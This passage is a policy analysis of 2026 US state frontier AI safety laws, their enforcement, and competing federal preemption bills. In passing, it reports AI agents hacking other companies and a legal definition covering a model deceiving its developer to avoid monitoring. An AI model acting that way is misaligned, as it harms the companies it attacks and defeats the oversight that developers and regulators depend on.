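The act also came under pressure from two Republicans in Congress. On 19 February, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to include it in his department's evaluation, along with Colorado's SB 24-205. The two laws "exemplify the conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent state regulations" that Trump wanted to address, they wrote in a letter excerpted in Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (2026). The evaluation never appeared, so the request had no visible effect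 on New York.

Hochul instead spent the year preparing the state to administer the law. Her plan for a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) was public by February (National Law Review, *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, 2026). The office got its first full-time employee only in September, about three months before the act takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The day she announced the hire, Hochul also announced that registration would start in November (*New York plans November registration push for large AI developers*, 2026).

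DIGIT opened its registration website on 10 November. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Smaller developers of frontier models do not have to register but must still report critical safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI companies.

A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act. DIGIT will oversee registration and incident reports, and James's unit will lead enforcement, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) also describes. James also assigned the unit to work on online scams, privacy, cybersecurity and several laws on chatbots and intimate images, StateScoop reported, so it may have less time for frontier AI.

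Groups like the Midas Project will be able to read the frameworks that companies publish in New York, but not the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. There is good reason for secrecy, since a report might describe a security hole that others could exploit, but the public will have to trust DIGIT to notice a late or misleading report. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed letting other states' officials see the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would give more officials a chance to spot a problem, including some from states with no frontier AI safety law.

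### Enforcement by states without a frontier law

Some of the most aggressive enforcement of 2026 came from Republican attorneys general whose states have no such law. In August, Iowa led 15 states in an inquiry into the Hugging Face hack. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, mainly under their consumer protection laws. All eight attorneys general were Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes.

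The suits focus on harm to children, but they also cover other conduct. Mayes, for example, accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers by failing to secure its test environments and concealing the resulting hacks. The states want injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. The states' general bans on deception may therefore apply to conduct that California officials placed outside SB 53. No judge has yet accepted this theory, and the states could struggle to show that a hack of another company misled ChatGPT's customers.

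These cases matter to safety advocates because they show that officials in both parties will take on a leading AI developer, and because they do not depend on the laws that the order threatened. A consumer protection law that covers every business fits much less naturally on a list of "onerous" AI laws than SB 53 does. But a consumer suit usually comes after the harm, and it does not give a state advance notice of how a company plans to control a dangerous model.

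### Illinois and the first required audits

Illinois's SB 315 suggests that advocates were still pursuing new laws after the order, not only defending old ones. Encode lists the act first among its recent wins, and its staff were beside Governor Pritzker when he signed it in July 2026. The act revived the requirement for annual outside audits that had failed in California with SB 1047.

Illinois has little to enforce yet because the law's main duties begin only in 2028. That gives the state time to prepare, and companies and Congress time to change the law before anyone has to comply.

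Advocates had less success elsewhere. According to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), Illinois was the only state close to enacting a new frontier AI safety law by early July. Connecticut adopted one part of the model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, but left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. Legislators in Massachusetts and New Jersey were still considering major proposals on frontier AI or chatbots. California and New York had both enacted full laws in 2025, but a difference of one state is too small to show a trend.

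### Fewer states, almost as many laws

The best statistical evidence that the order slowed states down is a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Brennen directs. The count includes all kinds of AI laws and compares totals on the same date in two different years.

| Enacted between 1 January and 1 July | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States with at least one new AI law | 39 | 29 |
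| AI laws | 121 | 109 |
| Data center laws | 27 | 28 |

The number of states enacting AI laws fell by about a quarter, but the number of laws fell by only a tenth. States that enacted AI laws passed an average of 3.8 each, up from 3.1 the year before. Brennen concluded that federal preemption efforts may have led fewer states to enact AI laws without dramatically reducing the total number of laws.

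Legislative calendars explain part of the fall. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they had none in 2026. If all four were among the 39 states in 2025, they account for four of the drop of ten. New Mexico and Wyoming hold shorter sessions in even-numbered years, mostly to pass a budget. Comparing 2026 with 2024 would be a fairer test of the order, but interest in AI grew so much between those years that this comparison would also be flawed.

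Brennen noted that ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session. This matters less than it seems, because some states were also still in session on 1 July 2025, and seven of them later passed their first AI law of that year. Even if all ten passed one in 2026, the total would reach only 39 states, compared with 46 for all of 2025.

Some legislatures may also have felt less need to act because they had already passed laws in 2025, such as bans on political deepfakes. Others may have been waiting to see what Congress would do, which would be an effect of the wider push for preemption but not necessarily of the order.

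There is little sign that the states with the most to lose held back most, as would be expected if the order were the main cause. Of the states where Republicans controlled the governorship and both chambers, 61 percent had enacted an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those where Democrats did. States without a new law had larger broadband allocations on average, $920.9 million against $742.2 million, but California's share explains much of the difference. Brennen calculated how the averages would look once California passed a law, though he appears to have switched the two results. By his own state counts, the averages would be $779.6 million for states with a law and $873.7 million for those without, a modest gap in which he saw no simple pattern.

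The topics of the new laws changed more clearly. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and Republicans fully controlled eight of the states that passed them. The order told officials not to propose preempting state laws on child safety or data centers, and states were active on both in 2026. Brennen thought this exception may have softened the order's chilling effect, but he expected both topics to attract attention anyway. States nearly stopped considering broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, the kind Trump had attacked.

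Counts of AI laws depend heavily on what each organization includes, so a drop from one organization's number to another's would not show that states had passed fewer laws. Evans and Langworthy put the 2025 total at 145, while Brennen's center counted 159. The Daily Herald reported in December 2025 that 38 states had adopted about 100 measures that year.

Safety advocates also had little to do with most of these laws. A state can pass ten bills on deepfakes and chatbots without addressing the risk of a mass-casualty attack. So the drop in the number of laws may show that the order discouraged some legislatures, but it is almost no evidence of whether Encode or its allies changed their strategy.

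### How the advocates describe their work

Encode's description of its work does not suggest a retreat from new legislation. In 2025 it sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025). After Pritzker signed SB 315, Encode still described its work as advocating for laws, building coalitions and influencing leaders. Its website listed eight recent wins, including the three frontier AI safety laws and the defeat of the moratorium in Congress. None of the eight was about enforcing a state AI law. But the page is written for supporters, so it may highlight new laws and leave out routine work such as checking companies' paperwork.

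Encode's staff list is consistent with a mix of passing new laws and defending enacted ones. Seve Christian, the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, now runs Encode's California policy, and that background would help with an amendment, an implementation dispute or a new bill. Brian McGrail, who analyzed the threat to broadband money while at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is now Encode's senior policy counsel. Jesse Rothman, in Boston, manages coalitions "advancing AI safety legislation and oversight" in the states and in Congress, according to Encode. These job descriptions do not show how much time anyone spends on new bills.

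Encode and ARI were already defending the states' right to regulate AI in the summer of 2025, months before the order, when Congress was considering the moratorium, so the claim of a shift is also wrong about the starting point. The difference in 2026 was that there were laws in force to monitor. SB 53 would have needed a watchdog that year even without the order.

Meanwhile, advocates and their allies were asking for further measures. On 3 September, Wiener, Bores and other lawmakers called for frontier companies to slow AI development. That month, Newsom signed two laws to build up independent checking of AI. SB 813 has the state certify organizations that can assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The group Fathom sponsored SB 813. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to a California State Assembly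 committee analysis.

On 18 September, Newsom set 2027 deadlines for agencies to carry out both laws in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). He also asked for advice on a kill switch, on outside verification of companies' safety reports, and on adding loss-of-control incidents to those developers must report. The last change would close the gap that Snow had described in August. Hochul also raised the possibility of a kill switch in September (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*).

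Newsom's officials went further in November, recommending that the state set safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. They also wanted the state to have authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on this advice. He planned to issue an order the following week so that agencies could prepare before the bills passed. His successor, Xavier Becerra, had already promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law", as quoted in Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026).

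Advocates cannot take all the credit for this. Newsom, who had vetoed a kill switch in 2024, attributed his change of course to AI agents that had hacked other companies and to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. Still, advocates seem to have added defensive work to their ambitious legislative program in 2026 rather than replacing that program.

### Did they write bills to survive a lawsuit?

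Copying SB 53 makes the RAISE Act easier to defend legally, because a company that already obeys one law can hardly call a near-identical second one a heavy new burden, and consistent rules weaken the complaint about a patchwork. MultiState (2025) suggested in October 2025, two months before the order, that aligning the two laws could strengthen both against federal preemption, so New York's amendments were not simply a reaction to Trump. Hochul may have cared as much about sparing companies a second set of rules.

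Another precaution is a severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part, such as the risk assessments in these acts. But legislatures have long put these clauses in all kinds of bills, so one in an AI law would not show that legislators had the AI Litigation Task Force in mind.

SB 315 is better evidence of what its supporters wanted. They could have copied SB 53, which would have been legally safer, but they added the audits, which expose the act to an additional compelled-speech claim.

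California's new proposals would carry more legal risk than SB 53 because a judge would take the interstate commerce argument against them more seriously. A state order to shut down a model could also cut off users in Texas, and a cap on recursive self-improvement would limit a company's research wherever it takes place.

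## What advocates would accept in a federal law

A new federal statute could override any state AI law, even one that a court would uphold under the Commerce Clause. People on both sides of the dispute over the order accept that Congress has this power and the president does not. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, who favors federal oversight of AI, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026 that Congress is the only branch with "the authority for broad preemption". Advocates who called the order unlawful had relied on the same point, but they disagree among themselves about how much state law Congress should displace and what it should offer in return.

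Congress could also have stopped the order. Senator Markey's December 2025 bill, the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, would have denied the administration money to carry it out. Axios reported that Markey also filed the bill as an amendment to the Senate's spending package and promised to push for a vote. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, worked on a separate attempt to block the order. Neither effort stopped the Justice Department, which was still citing the order in court in August 2026. A funding ban would not have prevented companies like xAI from suing states themselves.

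### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, as many do with the federal minimum wage. A ceiling stops states from going further than the federal rule. If Congress gave AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a state could shorten the deadline to 24 hours under a floor, but under a ceiling the state's deadline would be void.

Ceilings also differ in how much state law they override. A wide one might stop states from regulating anything about how companies build AI models. A narrow one would override a state duty only where Congress had created a similar federal duty. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this "one-to-one preemption". During 2026, the main proposals moved from ceilings toward floors.

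| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Floor or ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Those that impose "undue burdens" | Ceiling of uncertain width |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June | Those "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Wide ceiling on development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Those on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models | Narrow ceiling |
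| Anthropic's draft, October | Some, in wording the company promised to rewrite | Ceiling of uncertain width |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act, November and December | None that are stronger than the federal law | Floor |

### The White House framework of March 2026

Section 8 of the order called for a legislative recommendation, and the White House published it in March as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The framework asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". That could cover a few laws or most of them, depending on what Congress considers undue. Jung saw the framework as a change of strategy, because lawsuits can challenge only one state law at a time.

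AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* had already warned that a weak federal standard could work like a moratorium, because it would block stricter state laws while requiring little of companies.

The same month, Senator Blackburn released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would preempt conflicting state laws. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the draft would limit state regulation of AI development but preserve some state consumer protection powers.

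Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell took a less direct approach. Their bill would establish in law the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and have it help other agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung expected this to let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so preempt state laws by implication. That seems unlikely, because courts infer field preemption from thorough federal regulation, and the bill's best practices would be voluntary.

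### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act on 4 June. The bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the text as saying that no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" such a law. States could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud, and regulate what happens after a company deploys a model.

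In return, the draft offered most of what frontier AI safety laws require and added federal oversight. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Outside companies licensed by CAISI would regularly audit them. CAISI would get $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules.

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compared the draft with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it might have covered some near misses that SB 53 leaves out. But the draft's definition omitted cases where a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, which SB 53 includes.

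The sponsors and the press described the draft's effect on state laws differently. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override laws like Illinois's SB 315. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a document from Trahan's office that contradicts this. The document listed California's AB 2013 among the laws the draft would preempt and said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise concluded that the draft could preempt all three frontier safety laws.

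Bullock thought it would reach much further. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he looked at how courts had read similar words. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", which a federal statute did not let states regulate. By the same logic, a state could not avoid preemption by presenting a rule about training as a rule about products. A state law would be preempted if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it develops a model.

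On that reading, the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's SB 26-189. It might also displace state laws on children's chatbots, since companies may have to meet some of those requirements during training. Bullock worried even more about the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI will be more capable. He concluded that the draft would do more harm than good, even though it contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed.

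Safety advocates rejected the draft's preemption clause. Brad Carson of ARI called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". ARI had already begun an advertising campaign in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. His condition for supporting a federal law was that it "should protect at least as much as it preempts", Roll Call reported.

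Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". If Bullock's broad reading is right, she is correct about those subjects, but on frontier safety the draft did offer audits, which no state except Illinois requires.

On 16 June more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. The signatories were 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). House Democrats' own commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

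### A narrower ceiling in July

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the safety provisions and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank whose AI policy director praised the bill, the new preemption clause would make federal rules take precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI.

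This was close to one-to-one preemption, and advocates responded much more warmly. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode's Nathan Calvin found it "meaningfully better" than the June draft, though he added that "some important issues remain". Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now described it as imperfect but the strongest federal bill on frontier AI so far. All three comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, so it leaves out the bill's opponents.

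The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits, also asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, a company might have no duty to report incidents to anyone while the Commerce Department wrote its rules.

The narrower clause also meant that safety advocates would bear most of the losses. The June draft threatened child-safety and civil rights laws as well as frontier AI safety laws, so the whole coalition opposed it. The July bill mostly spared child-safety and civil rights laws, but safety advocates would have to accept the loss of states' power over audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

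### The September letters

By September, senators were working on a bill of their own. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on the 10th that members of both parties might introduce one as early as the following week. On the 16th, a coalition sent Senate leaders its minimum terms. The signatories included ARI, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, along with groups that are not mainly concerned with frontier AI, such as Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. They made three demands in the letter, published by ARI (2026):

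- The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models, and companies should not be able to refuse.
- The federal law should be a strong floor that lets states add their own rules.

They warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Their third demand was that Congress preserve the states' right to go further however good the federal law is, which rules out trading state laws for stronger federal standards too. Encode had welcomed the July bill despite its preemption clause, so it was now asking for more than that bill offered. It may have changed its mind after the summer's hacks by AI agents, which the letter cites, or it may have praised the July bill as progress without accepting all its terms.

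Eight days later, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI companies immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Keith Ellison insisted that a federal law leave state AI regulation alone and give state attorneys general full authority to enforce the federal rules. In June, Trahan's office had already promised them a role in enforcement. That promise met only half of the request, because enforcing federal standards would not let a state set stricter ones.

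### Anthropic's draft

Jung noted that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had argued earlier in the year that courts should read any preemption clause narrowly, "with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress and that would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic responded that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company may therefore have intended narrower preemption than it wrote.

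Safety advocates also objected that the draft offered too little in return. Evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, was among the critics. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared it could prevent stronger regulation later. He also thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop.

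That last claim is plausible. In June the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, without first persuading a judge. But Bullock, who wants strong federal regulation, had criticized that action because the company got no due process. A court hearing would provide some due process. However, requiring the government to prove imminent catastrophe could leave it unable to act on a serious but uncertain danger.

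### Three bills that leave stronger state laws in place

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

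Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day and a discussion draft later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bills differ considerably in how far they meet the coalition's September demands.

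| September demand | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Developers need approval before release | Yes |
| Evaluation by outsiders | By independent organizations | By independent organizations | By government staff inside the companies |
| States may go further | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The revised FRONTIER Act gives the advocates what they wanted on state laws but not the binding standards that were their top priority. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to everything they asked for, and in some ways goes further. It would hold developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

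The SAFE AI Act's sponsors defended the floor in different terms. Jacobs wanted states to be able to adopt "stronger protections for their communities", while Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy's support shows that a Republican can favor a floor on the same states' rights grounds on which Republican governors and legislators had opposed the order.

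But Maloy was the only Republican formally backing any of the three. Obernolte, who had co-led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, had not joined the new version, though he was still talking to Trahan. His absence suggests that a bill may lose Republican votes by giving up preemption, although he had not publicly given that as his reason.

Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats will control. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a weaker bill before this Congress ended. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, named two possibilities, the July version of the FRONTIER Act and a bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating. The Thune-Klobuchar talks seemed far from a deal.

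### Should advocates trade state power for federal duties?

Bullock makes the most detailed case for accepting a narrow preemption clause in exchange for starting to build a federal regulator now. He argues that only the federal government has the staff, expertise and legal powers to manage serious national security risks from AI, and that it needs years to build a capable regulator. He warns that if it waits for a disaster, it will improvise, as he thinks it did with export controls in June.

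Bullock also thinks safety advocates would give up less than they fear, because state laws are weaker than they look. SB 53 lets a company comply with a vague document. He cites xAI, whose framework describes its precautions only in "cursory and general terms". Under Illinois's SB 315, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, who will have a reason to go easy on them, and the state has no explicit power to write rules that would prevent this. A federal agency could set minimum standards for frameworks and take away a lax auditor's license.

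Opponents of a trade doubt that the federal government would use such powers. Carson pointed out that state legislators had acted on technology over two decades while Congress stalled. Bullock himself admits that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the program, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If the federal law were a ceiling, states could do nothing if the department enforced it badly, whereas a floor would let California keep its own rules and have its own attorney general enforce them.

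The two sides disagree partly because they expect different things from the states over the next few years. If states would otherwise pass much stronger laws by 2029, accepting even a temporary ceiling would give up a lot. California's plans for safety standards and emergency shutdowns suggest that at least one state would pass such laws. If most states would keep copying SB 53, a one-to-one trade would give up little and could gain a national audit system. Bullock's position reflects both possibilities, since he would trade away today's disclosure laws but not the states' broader power to regulate AI development.

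In July he predicted that an "overwhelming majority of the AI safety community" would support or at least tolerate a bill limited to one-to-one preemption. The warm response to the FRONTIER Act later that month supports his prediction. The September letter is evidence against it, because several of the most important groups signed a demand for a floor. The demand may have been an opening position for negotiations with the Senate, but by December three bills included a floor, so the groups had less reason to settle for a ceiling.

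AVERI's proposal could narrow the disagreement. If Congress let state laws stand until federal rules were in force, advocates would not have to trust that the new regulator would be set up. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if that bill displaced state laws on the day it passed, developers could spend a year and a half with few state or federal safety duties. But groups that want proof that the regulator does its job well would need a later trigger for displacing state laws, such as a vote in Congress after the first round of audits.

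### The industry's objection to a floor

A federal floor would leave in place the differing state laws that trade groups have complained about since before the order. A developer would have to follow the new federal rules and then check whether California, New York, Illinois or any other state had gone further. Companies wanted one rule in place of many, and a floor would add another. Obernolte and Trahan accepted this reasoning in June when they called for "one national standard". Jung thought a patchwork was inevitable without a compromise in Congress.

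The objection correctly describes what a floor does, but a good federal law could still reduce the paperwork. If Congress passed an incident-reporting standard that California, New York and Illinois accepted in place of their own, as their laws allow, a company could send its reports to a single federal office without Congress preempting any state law. States could extend that arrangement to safety frameworks and audits. They would also have less reason to pass new laws if the federal one worked.

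None of this would give companies certainty, because a state could withdraw its acceptance or add a stricter duty the following year. Start-ups would gain little either way, because most of the state rules that affect them are outside these bills. The largest developers have the most to lose from a federal floor, because they would face both a federal regulator and states like California that want the power to shut down a model.
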